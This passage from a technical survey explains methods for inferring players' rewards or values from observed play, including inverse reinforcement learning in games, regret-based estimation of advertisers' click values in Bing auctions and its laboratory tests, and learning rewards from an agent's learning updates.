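The terms in the large brackets come from errors in the player's own policy, in the transitions and in the co-player's policy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and TV measures the distance between two policies. The factor in front is larger when the co-player rarely uses some actions. If the co-player uses an action one time in ten, the factor multiplies the other errors by about 100.

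Their sample bound for the regularised case is of order

$$\frac{N_S\,N_1\,N_2}{\Delta^{4}\,\epsilon^{2}}\cdot\Big(\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\Big)^{2},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of states, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the two players' numbers of actions, and $\Delta$ is the probability of the rarest action. The error $\epsilon$ is the most that any player could gain by deviating from the policies that the recovered rewards lead to. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies the bound by 16. The bound also grows with the number of joint actions, and ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million of those. It assumes that the observer can sample any state and joint action at will, which a record of play doesn't allow.

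### How fast an observer can learn the set

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, worked out the best possible rates for estimating the whole feasible set in two-player games without states, when the observer sees independent rounds of play from a fixed equilibrium. An estimate is within $\epsilon$ if every payoff matrix in either the estimated or the true set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in every entry.

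For exact equilibria, this is impossible without a further assumption. Suppose the column player always plays action 1 and the row player always plays action 2. Then the row player's payoffs must satisfy $a\le c$. If the row player instead plays action 1 with probability one in a million, they must satisfy $a=c$. A thousand rounds would almost certainly look the same in both cases, but the feasible sets are far apart.

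Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that every action in use has a probability of at least $\pi_{\min}$. With $n$ actions per player and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the number of rounds needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\!\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The left-hand term covers finding out which actions the players use at all, which takes about 300 rounds for $\pi_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. The other covers estimating how often they use them. If the players are only near equilibrium, meaning nobody could gain more than $\alpha$ by switching, the observer no longer needs a minimum probability, and the requirement becomes $(n+\log(1/\delta))/(\epsilon^2\alpha)$ when $\epsilon$ is small. The observer can achieve both rates by counting how often each player takes each action and returning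 every payoff matrix for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium, or near enough to one.

These rates describe how quickly the estimate approaches the true set, but the true set can be large. In the equal-mixing game, a perfect estimate still includes both payoffs that reward matching and payoffs that reward mismatching. Barbara and colleagues also leave the case where players are still learning for future work.

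### Inferring payoffs and rationality together

The regularised equation contains the temperature, which an observer rarely knows. In zero-sum games, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates it along with the payoffs. Only the ratio of payoffs to temperature affects play, as the previous section noted, so a careful player with little at stake looks the same as a careless player with a lot at stake.

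The method assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Estimate both players' action frequencies.
2. Use the logarithms of the frequency ratios to set up linear equations, and solve them by least squares for $\theta/\tau$.
3. Assume that the length of the vector $\theta$ is known, and use it to separate $\theta$ from $\tau$.

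This gives a unique answer if the equations determine all the weights and play is not uniform. A game with ten actions per player has 100 payoffs but gives only 18 equations, so the method needs the number of features to be small. Matching pennies fails the second condition because its players play both actions equally often at every temperature.

In simulations with five features, 10,000 rounds and a true temperature of 2, the blind method's average error in $\theta$ was 0.12, where the true vector had length 1. A standard method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct temperature, 0.50 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when given 4. The two larger errors are almost exactly what one would expect if the relative weights were about right but the scale of the rewards was wrong by the same factor as the temperature. The blind method avoids these errors because the length of $\theta$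 is set in advance. If that length is wrong, its temperature estimate is off by the same factor. Play therefore reveals the relative weights but not the scale of the rewards, which has to come from another source.

### Rewards that fail with new players

An observer who only wants to predict the same players in the same game can tolerate most of this ambiguity. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when the co-players change. They inferred each player's reward separately, treating the others' observed policies as part of the environment. In a version of keep-away, the resulting policies were close to equilibrium. The most either player could gain by deviating averaged 0.07, compared with 41 for random play.

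The game of chicken shows the weakness. Two drivers approach a junction, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. Fu and colleagues gave their method an equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. The method inferred rewards that favour swerving for driver 1 (0.255, compared with −0.245 for going straight) and going straight for driver 2, whatever the other driver does. These rewards reproduce the observed play perfectly. But if driver 1 meets someone who always swerves, its true payoffs favour going straight, while the inferred ones still favour swerving.

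They then measured the cost in a simulated first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The method inferred one bidder's reward from play against three rivals, and the researchers then replaced these with rivals who valued the item less. The bidder's average payoffs, given by its true reward, were:

| Strategy based on | Original rivals | New rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
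| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copying the original bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward inferred by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred valuation only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

With the neural network's reward, the bidder lost 13% of the achievable payoff against the original rivals and 21% against the new ones. This was no better than copying the old bids, although the results for copying varied a lot between runs. The last method was given the auction's payoff rule and had to infer only how much the bidder valued the item. With that method, the bidder lost about 1%. So the inferred reward transferred well when the observer already knew most of the game. As another remedy, Fu and colleagues suggest watching the same player against different co-players, which requires less prior knowledge.

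### Why copying the players doesn't solve the problem

An observer who wants to play well rather than explain the play might copy the players' policies without inferring their rewards. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for judging such a copy. The value gap is how much less a player earns when everyone follows the copied policies than when everyone follows the originals. The regret gap is the difference between how much a player could gain by deviating from the copied policies and how much by deviating from the originals. With a single agent the two gaps are equal, but with several agents the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is large.

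Suppose two shops keep their prices high because each would respond to a price cut with a cut of its own. The record contains only high prices, so a program that imitates one of the shops learns to charge the high price but has no data on how to respond to a cut. It earns what the original shop earned until the other shop tries a lower price. If the program doesn't respond, the other shop can keep undercutting it.

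Tang and colleagues prove the point with a cooperative game of $H$ steps, in which the demonstrators follow a path with zero reward. If player 1 leaves this path at the start, it reaches a state that never occurs in the record. The demonstrators would both choose action 3 there, and then player 1 couldn't gain by deviating again. The copied policies choose action 1 instead, which lets player 1 deviate to a path with a reward of 1 per step. The demonstrators and the copied policies behave identically in every recorded state, but the demonstrators' regret is zero and the copied policies' regret is $H-2$, or 98 in a 100-step game. Both players benefit from the deviation in this game, but the record would be just as uninformative if one player's gain were the other's loss.

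The returns of MA-AIRL and MAMQL in the previous section come from copied policies playing with each other, so they measure value but not protection against a co-player who deviates.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any method that learns only from a record of play, there is a game in which the possible gain from deviating stays constant even with unlimited demonstrations and known transitions. Copying does work if the demonstrators visit every state often enough. Otherwise the learner has to ask them what they would do in the states that a deviation leads to. Tang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does this, but it checks every possible deviation, and the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. Freihaut and colleagues avoid checking every deviation, but the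 number of queries in their guarantee grows as $1/\epsilon^8$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted gain from deviating, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of queries by 256.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that ordinary copying is safe if each demonstrator's strategy is the best one whatever the others do. A player can then gain at most an amount of order $n\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating, where $n$ is the number of players and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the average copying error in the states on record. The shops don't meet this condition, since a high price is only worthwhile if the other shop responds to price cuts. They also show that matching how often the demonstrators visit each state isn't enough, even if the demonstrators visit every state, because different actions can produce the same visits and very different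 rewards.

### Separating altruism from a player's own goals

A cook who passes an onion to a colleague may like passing onions, or may want the colleague to succeed. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* models player $i$'s effective reward in a group of $n$ as

$$R_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the player's intrinsic reward, which is what it wants for itself, and $w_i$ is its altruism. A selfish player has $w_i=0$, and a player with a negative $w_i$ gains from others' losses.

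The solution, like the remedy that Fu and colleagues suggested, is to observe each player in more than one group. Changing the co-players changes the transitions a player faces and the people whose welfare it takes into account. In one group, a wrong guess about the player's intrinsic reward might compensate for a wrong guess about its altruism, but the same two errors won't cancel in another group. The main theorem concerns $n+1$ players in noisy equilibrium, each observed in two groups of $n$. If behaviour differs enough between the groups, the observer can determine every player's altruism exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant. For a two-player game, observing three players in all three pairs can be enough.

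One Bayesian method first estimates the players' policies and then favours rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. On random three-player games with 512 states, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. When the same amount of data came from a single group, its error was 0.35. MAMQL, which also used data from only one group, had an error of 0.86.

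They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, two of whom work at a time. After inferring the cooks' intrinsic rewards, they replaced one cook with an AI partner whose altruism they could set. With rewards from the new method, the partner behaved almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards, across settings from strongly hostile to strongly altruistic. With MAMQL's rewards, increasing the partner's altruism didn't help the remaining cook and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was promoting goals the cook didn't have.

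The simulated players followed the noisy equilibrium that the theorem assumes, and the observer knew the transitions. The model also assumes that each player is equally altruistic towards everyone and that the players already know each other's intrinsic rewards. Without this knowledge, their behaviour would change as they learned what the others wanted, and there would be no fixed equilibrium to observe.

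## Inferring bidders' values in Microsoft's search advertising auctions

A search engine runs an ad auction whenever someone enters a query. Play in these auctions seldom settles into an equilibrium, because new campaigns start every day and some advertisers change their bids several times an hour. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) inferred how much a click was worth to advertisers on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, without assuming equilibrium. They assumed only that each advertiser had small regret, meaning that no single bid, used throughout, would have earned it much more than its actual bids did. This assumption is weaker than Nash equilibrium, in which players have no regret, because players can also have no regret outside equilibrium.

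### How the auction works

Each advertiser bids an amount per click. Microsoft multiplies each bid by a score for the ad, ranks the ads by the result, and gives the highest-ranked ads the positions where people click most. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. If two ads have equal scores and the advertisers bid $2.00 and $1.20, the higher bidder pays $1.20 a click. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction.

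Advertisers in such an auction often do better by bidding less than a click is worth to them, which is called shading. Suppose a click is worth $2.00 to an advertiser, the top position brings 100 clicks at $1.20 each, and the next brings 80 clicks at $0.50 each. The advertiser would make a profit of $80 in the top position and $120 in the next, so it should bid less than $1.20. An observer therefore can't assume that a bid equals the advertiser's value for a click.

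Nekipelov and colleagues treat the many auctions between bid changes as one round. If a click is worth $v$ to an advertiser that bids $b$ in round $t$, the advertiser's average profit per auction is $vP_t(b)-C_t(b)$, where $P_t(b)$ is the probability of a click and $C_t(b)$ is the expected payment. They assume that $v$ stays the same throughout the data.

### From regret to a range of values

The advertiser's regret is at most $\epsilon$ if, for every alternative bid $b'$,

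$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[vP_t(b_t)-C_t(b_t)\big]\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[vP_t(b')-C_t(b')\big]-\epsilon.$$

The left-hand side is what the advertiser earned, and the sum on the right is what it would have earned by bidding $b'$ in all $T$ rounds against the same rival bids. Let $\Delta P(b')$ be the resulting increase in the average probability of a click and $\Delta C(b')$ the increase in the average payment. The condition then becomes

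$$v\,\Delta P(b')\;\le\;\Delta C(b')+\epsilon.$$

The rationalizable set contains every pair $(v,\epsilon)$ that satisfies this for all alternative bids.

This example counts clicks and dollars over the whole record instead of per auction. Suppose a higher bid would have won the advertiser 10 more clicks for $8 more, and a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $10. If the advertiser has no regret, the 10 extra clicks were worth at most $8 and the 20 clicks were worth at least $10, so the value per click, $v$, is between $0.50 and $0.80. If the observer allows a total regret of $2, the range widens to between $0.40 and $1.00.

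Suppose another lower bid would have lost 5 clicks and saved $5. For the advertiser to have zero regret, $v$ would now have to be at least $1.00 and at most $0.80, so no value fits. The smallest regret possible at any value is about $0.67, when $v$ is about $0.87. This can happen if the advertiser wasted money while trying out different bids.

The set is convex because profit is linear in the single unknown $v$. For each alternative bid, $\Delta P$ and $\Delta C$ are constants, so the points that satisfy the inequality are those on one side of a straight line in the plane of $v$ and $\epsilon$. The points that satisfy all such inequalities form a convex set. For a given regret, the possible values therefore form an interval, and the observer only needs to find its two ends. In other games, the set can have almost any shape.

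To compute the set, Nekipelov and colleagues:

1. List every possible bid in whole cents, up to a maximum.
2. Work out $\Delta P$ and $\Delta C$ for each bid from the recorded auctions.
3. For each level of regret on a grid, take the smallest upper limit on $v$ from the bids that would have won more clicks, and the largest lower limit from those that would have won fewer.
4. Find the smallest regret at which the lower limit does not exceed the upper one.

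Microsoft can do this because it knows the rivals' bids and scores. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that the set can be calculated exactly with such data. An observer who doesn't know what other bids would have won has to estimate the set, which requires the bidders to experiment enough and to reveal how likely they were to try each bid.

The data alone don't rule out any value, since every $v$ belongs to the set for a large enough $\epsilon$. What narrows the range is the observer's belief that regret was small. That belief could be wrong even about clever bidders. Rivals who are learning might have responded to a different bid, but the calculation keeps their bids as they were. Bidders who keep prices low by threatening to retaliate could therefore have high regret and still earn more than they would in any equilibrium of a single auction.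 (In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, a 2025 paper on no-regret learners, the observer narrows down the payoffs by offering payments.)

### How much data it takes

There are too many auctions to replay them all, so Nekipelov and colleagues worked from a sample. If $\Delta P$ and $\Delta C$ have no sudden jumps or very steep sections, the error in the estimated set shrinks in proportion to

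$$\Big(\frac{\log N}{N}\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $N$ is the number of sampled auctions. A 2010 method by Athey and Nekipelov, which assumes equilibrium, has an error of order $N^{-1/3}$. At a million auctions the two rates differ by a factor of about 2.4, leaving aside constants, so dropping the equilibrium assumption costs little in sampling error. But the equilibrium method's estimate approaches a single value, and the regret-based estimate approaches a set that may be wide, like the feasible sets of the previous section.

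### The Bing advertisers

Nekipelov and colleagues analysed one week of bids from nine accounts in the same industry. They chose accounts that often changed their bids and therefore probably used bidding software. Each account had many listings, each pairing an ad with a keyword and having its own bid. For every listing, the researchers picked the value that minimised relative regret. A relative regret of 0.1 means the advertiser earned 90% of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

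Advertisers typically shaded their bids, which averaged around 60% of the estimated value. For about 30% of the listings, relative regret was practically zero or negative. (Regret can be negative, as it was in the 100-round matching game.) The other 70% were spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.4. Nekipelov and colleagues think bidding had settled for the low-regret listings and advertisers were still learning on the rest, although at one point they put the settled share at half rather than 30%. One listing with higher regret had a steadily rising bid, which fits this interpretation. Where advertisers seemed to be learning, they shaded slightly more on listings with more regret.

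The researchers couldn't check the estimates because nobody knew what the clicks were worth to these advertisers. The estimates are also least convincing for the listings that seemed to be learning. If a listing has a relative regret of 0.4, its owner missed 40% of the available profit even at the value that makes its bidding look best, and there is no obvious reason to think that value is the true one.

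### A laboratory auction with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the approach on 120 people to whom they had assigned values. The participants played in 24 groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second, and players could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the groups used Bing's type of auction and half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. For each auction type, players in half the groups knew their values, and those in the other half had to work them out from their earnings.

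The players changed their bids more and more often as the game went on, even in the VCG auction. But their regret fell, and in the second half of the game it averaged 10–20% of the best achievable profit, depending on the type of auction and what the players knew. It was below 6% for players with the highest value and above 50% for those with the lowest. Low-value players should usually end up in the worst positions, but they kept overbidding to try to win.

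High regret therefore doesn't always indicate learning. Some of the Bing listings whose bids seemed to reflect learning might have belonged to advertisers with persistently low values relative to their rivals. The comparison is only rough, because the frustration that Nisan and Noti suspect in their players wouldn't affect bidding software.

Using the second half of each game, Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value as the one that gave the player's bids the smallest regret. In the VCG auction, the error was 23.4% of the true value, the same as from using the player's average bid as the estimate. In Bing's type of auction, it was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the improvement over the worse of these two was statistically significant. All the methods did badly on low-value players, and in Bing's type of auction the regret-based method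 overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average.

### Quantal regret

The smallest-regret estimate ignores how quickly regret rises on either side of it. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, illustrate the problem with a game from an experiment by Selten and Chmura. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player's payoff for Up against Left is hidden, and the task is to infer it:

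| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up: payoff | $x$ | 0 |
| Up: share of rounds | 7% | 4% |
| Down: payoff | 9 | 10 |
| Down: share of rounds | 61% | 28% |

If the players were in equilibrium, Up and Down would be equally good against a column player who chooses Left 68% of the time, which gives $x\approx13.7$. Among whole numbers, 13 gives the smallest regret. The row player's regret would be only 0.33 per round if $x$ were 10, but 1.47 if $x$ were 16. People are more likely to make mistakes that lose them little, so 10 is more plausible than 16.

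Quantal regret takes this into account by averaging over all candidate values and giving less weight to those that imply more regret:

$$\hat v=\frac{\sum_v v\,e^{-\lambda R(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda R(v)}}.$$

Here $R(v)$ is the regret the player would have if its value were $v$, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly regret counts against a value. As a rule of thumb, Nisan and Noti choose $\lambda$ so that extra regret of about 3% of a typical payoff makes a value about 2.7 times less likely. In the example, $\lambda=3$ gives an estimate of 10.2, compared with the true payoff of 10.

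They tested the method on all of Selten and Chmura's data, which cover 12 games and 108 sessions. In each session, eight people played one game for 200 rounds with changing partners. The researchers hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the rest. They also reanalysed their own auctions, this time using all 1,500 rounds. The table gives root mean square errors, which count large errors more heavily, in payoff points for the games and in coins for the auctions:

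| Data | Equilibrium methods | Smallest regret | Quantal regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auction | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Bing's type of auction | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

For the type of auction in the last row, guessing the average value of 33 coins for every player would have given an error of about 8.5. The equilibrium methods did worse than that, and the smallest-regret method did only slightly better. These results used absolute regret. Nekipelov and colleagues used relative regret on the Bing data, which gave an error of 11.06 in this type of auction, so their estimates for individual listings deserve little confidence.

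Quantal regret was clearly more accurate, but part of its advantage may come from the range of candidate values. In the auctions this range was 1 to 60, with a midpoint close to the true average of 33. Averaging pulls estimates towards the middle of the range, which helps when the true values are near it. In the two-player games, wider ranges increased the error. In the six games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, Nisan and Noti used this fact to combine the estimates from both players. Quantal regret then had a larger error (1.94) than the smallest-regret method (1.66).

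### Comparison with behavioural theories

Nash equilibrium is a weak baseline when the players are human. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) used the same 108 sessions to compare quantal regret with four theories that allow for human limitations. One is the quantal response equilibrium described earlier, in which players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. In action sampling, players remember a few of their opponents' past actions and choose the best response to them. In payoff sampling, they remember a few payoffs from each of their own actions and choose the action with the highest total. In impulse balance, players feel drawn towards the action that would have earned more last time, and losses count double. They settle where the pulls in each direction are equal.

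| Method | Root mean square error | Estimates within 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Quantal regret's error differs slightly from the earlier table because Noti used a finer grid of candidate payoffs. The four behavioural theories were close to the truth more often than quantal regret, but they also made more large errors. Only impulse balance had a significantly higher error than quantal regret. The comparison slightly favoured the behavioural theories, since Noti took the settings for three of them, such as how many past actions a player remembers, from fits to these same experiments, while quantal regret used its rule of thumb. Quantal regret also works for auctions without modification, whereas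 a behavioural theory needs a new derivation for each type of game.

Two 2026 papers tested their methods on simulated players. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, looked for the payoffs that minimise the total amount players could have gained by acting differently. In a simulated market of competing firms, their method stayed accurate with noisy data, while an older equilibrium method failed. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, modelled players who respond noisily to each other's last action, and tested the model on artificial games of chicken and simulated traffic. Hartline's review cites Nisan and Noti's experiments for evidence from human subjects.

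### Tests on real markets

Real markets offer more data than laboratory experiments, but the bidders' true values are unknown, so inferred values can't be checked against them. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applies the rationalizable set to an advertising market in which bidders have budgets, and finds sets with very different shapes from those found for Bing. In that market, some bidders could have won many more ad displays, or paid much less for each one, by changing their bids slightly.

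Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extended the approach to games in which players have private information and found a more principled way to decide how much regret to allow. Computer scientists have proved how fast the regret of standard learning algorithms shrinks, so the number of rounds gives an upper limit on the regret of a player who uses one. Lomys and Magnolfi used this limit to estimate the costs of the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones, and found average markups of $21 to $51 per device. The limit holds only if the sellers use such algorithms.

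Another way to test inferred values is to see whether they help predict later bids. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) did this with two weeks of Bing data covering 13 popular keywords and thousands of bidders. Noti and Syrgkanis estimated each bidder's value by quantal regret, which gave steadier estimates from day to day than the smallest-regret method. They then assumed that bidders gradually move their bids in whichever direction would have been more profitable, and estimated how fast bidders do this. This model predicted bids better than one in which bidders always choose the best response to the latest competition. It did about as well as standard machine learning when market conditions stayed the same, and significantly better when they changed.

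The predictions improved further when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that advertisers also care about being seen, even when nobody clicks. If they do, the 2015 estimates attribute to clicks some of what advertisers were paying for visibility, which would make their bids look more heavily shaded than they were.

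## Inferring a reward from one agent as it learns

The auction methods tolerate learning by allowing each bidder some regret. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) uses the learning itself as evidence. An observer watches an agent improve at a task and looks for the reward function that would explain each change in its behaviour. An expert mostly shows what to do, while a learner also makes mistakes and corrects them, which shows what to avoid.

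In one example, Bob watches his friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob doesn't speak their language, so he has to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play changes, and he hopes to end up playing better than she does. In the formal version, the learner faces a Markov decision process with a fixed transition function, and the observer sees states and actions but no rewards. The observer assumes that the learner's reward function stays the same and that its policy keeps improving. This version has only one learner, but later work extends the problem to several agents learning at once.

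### What two successive policies reveal

Jacq and colleagues model each change as a soft policy improvement:

$$\pi_2(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the value under the old policy $\pi_1$, including the randomness bonus weighted by the temperature $\tau$, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The simplest case is a single choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, at temperature 1. With no later rewards, $Q$ is just the reward. The new policy chooses the actions with probabilities $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$ and $1/(e+1)\approx0.27$, whatever the old policy was. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by 1, the reward gap. Rewards of 5 and 4 would have produced the same policy, so the observer can infer the gap between the rewards but not their level.

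With more than one state, taking logarithms gives

$$\tau\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-\tau\ln Z(s).$$

The last term depends only on the state. Adding such a term to the action values has the same effect as shaping the reward, so $\tau\ln\pi_2$ is the action value of some shaped reward $\bar r$, still under the old policy. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which means that

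$$\tau\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)=\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'\mid s')\big[\tau\ln\pi_2(a'\mid s')-\tau\ln\pi_1(a'\mid s')\big].$$

The sum equals $-\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. Rearranging gives

$$\bar r(s,a)=\tau\ln\pi_2(a\mid s)+\tau\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\big].$$

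An observer who knows both policies, the transition function, the discount factor and the temperature can calculate the right-hand side. The result is a reward with the same optimal policy as the true reward.

The KL term corrects for the fact that the learner hasn't finished learning. Suppose the learner can stop and collect a reward of 1, or continue for no immediate reward to a second choice between 3 and −3. Temperature and discount factor are both 1, and the learner starts by choosing at random. Stopping is then worth 1 and continuing is worth 0.69, all of it from the randomness bonus, so after one update the learner continues only 42% of the time. An observer who took this for expert behaviour would conclude that stopping is better. But the same update makes the learner choose 3 almost every time at the second choice. The KL divergence there is 2.31, which raises the recovered reward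 for continuing to $\ln0.42+2.31\approx1.45$, compared with $\ln0.58\approx-0.55$ for stopping. The difference of 2 is what the learner would gain by continuing and choosing 3 instead of stopping.

### Did the observer outperform the learner?

Jacq and colleagues first checked the formula on a small grid world, giving the observer the learner's exact policies at two stages. The first policy scored −19.7 and the second scored 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

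An observer usually has only recorded behaviour, so the algorithm first fits a policy to each batch of records and estimates the KL divergences between successive policies. Because each improvement has its own unknown shaping, the algorithm then searches for one reward function that fits all the improvements, with a separate shaping term for each. In large environments this search can get stuck in poor solutions, so it starts from a reward that would lead an agent to imitate the learner's last policy.

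They tested this on learners that used four different methods, giving the observer 1,000 state–action pairs after each update. It always assumed soft policy improvement with a temperature of 0.7, when the true temperature was 0.3. (This mistake is fairly harmless, because $\tau$ multiplies the whole formula and so only changes the scale of the reward.)

| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
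| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the learners. It scored slightly lower than the Q-learner, although the difference was well within the spread between runs.

In simulated robot tasks, the learner trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The observer started from a copy of the learner's last observed policy and trained on the recovered reward. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 in Reacher (moving an arm to a target), 1.40 in HalfCheetah and 1.53 in Ant (both running tasks). In Hopper (a one-legged robot), it scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first observed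 policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded, but they didn't test this.

The three successes show that the recovered reward was good enough to improve on everything the observer had seen. But Jacq and colleagues stopped the learner early (for Reacher, the observer saw only updates 10 to 20), so the results don't show that the observer would beat a learner that had finished training.

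### Learners that follow a gradient

Soft policy improvement recalculates the whole policy at each update. Many learning algorithms instead take small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the expected return fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) introduces LOGEL, a method based on this kind of learner. LOGEL allows for updates that make the policy worse, which can happen when a gradient step is too long.

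LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\omega$. If the learner's policy has parameters $\theta_t$, its next parameters are

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t\,G_t\,\omega,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The matrix $G_t$ contains the derivatives of the expected feature totals with respect to the policy parameters. Writing $\Delta_t$ for the observed change $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$, the observer chooses the weights that best account for $m$ such changes:

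$$\min_\omega\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big\|\Delta_t-\eta_t G_t\,\omega\big\|^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

$$\hat\omega=\Big(\sum_t\eta_t^2\,G_t^\top G_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\eta_t\,G_t^\top\Delta_t.$$

The inverse exists only if the features affect the policy parameters in sufficiently different ways. If they don't, a penalty on large weights makes the answer unique.

In the example with rewards 1 and 0, let $\theta$ be the log-odds of choosing the better action. At even odds, the gradient is 0.25 times the reward gap. With a learning rate of 0.4, $\theta$ rises by 0.1, and the probability of the better action goes from 50% to 52.5%. An observer who knows the learning rate calculates the gap correctly as $0.1/(0.4\times0.25)=1$. An observer who assumes soft policy improvement at temperature 1 calculates it as $\ln(0.525/0.475)\approx0.1$. Both identify the better action,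 but their estimates of how much better it is differ by a factor of ten.

When the observer has only trajectories, LOGEL proceeds as follows:

1. Fit policy parameters to each batch of trajectories by behaviour cloning.
2. Estimate each $G_t$ from the same trajectories, with the formulas that reinforcement learning algorithms use to estimate their own gradients.
3. Guess the learning rates and solve for the weights. Then hold the weights fixed and set each learning rate to $\eta_t=g_t^\top\Delta_t/(g_t^\top g_t)$, where $g_t=G_t\hat\omega$, or to a small positive number if that is larger. Repeat until the values settle.

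If the learning rates are unknown, the scale of the reward can't be determined, because doubling every rate and halving every weight predicts the same changes. Ramponi and colleagues therefore rescale the weights before comparing them with the true ones. They also prove an error bound with two parts, one that shrinks as the observer sees more updates and one that shrinks only with more trajectories per update. In their grid world the second part made no visible difference, and the observer recovered the weights from only five short trajectories per policy once it had seen several updates.

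### How LOGEL performed

Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with the 2019 method on a grid with five kinds of area. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four types of learner they tried, including Q-learning and soft policy improvement, which don't follow the gradient. The 2019 method failed on the gradient learner, and it needed data from more updates than LOGEL did for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

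In the robot tasks, Ramponi and colleagues report learning curves instead of final scores, so they give no number to compare with the 1.54 for Reacher. They conclude that LOGEL found a good reward in both Reacher and Hopper, although the observer learned more slowly in Reacher. They also conclude that the 2019 method failed again in Hopper. LOGEL had a considerable advantage here because they gave it suitable features, which in Hopper were the distance moved and the size of the action. The 2019 method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

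Ramponi and colleagues also tested LOGEL on a simulated driver learning to join a road with priority traffic. After ten updates, LOGEL put 94.2% of the total weight on avoiding crashes and 4.0% on the time penalty, while the true figures are 99.8% and 0.17%. They call the two sets of weights quite similar, but a crash is as bad as about 24 time steps of delay under the recovered reward and nearly 600 under the true one. A car trained on the recovered weights might accept risks that the original driver would not.

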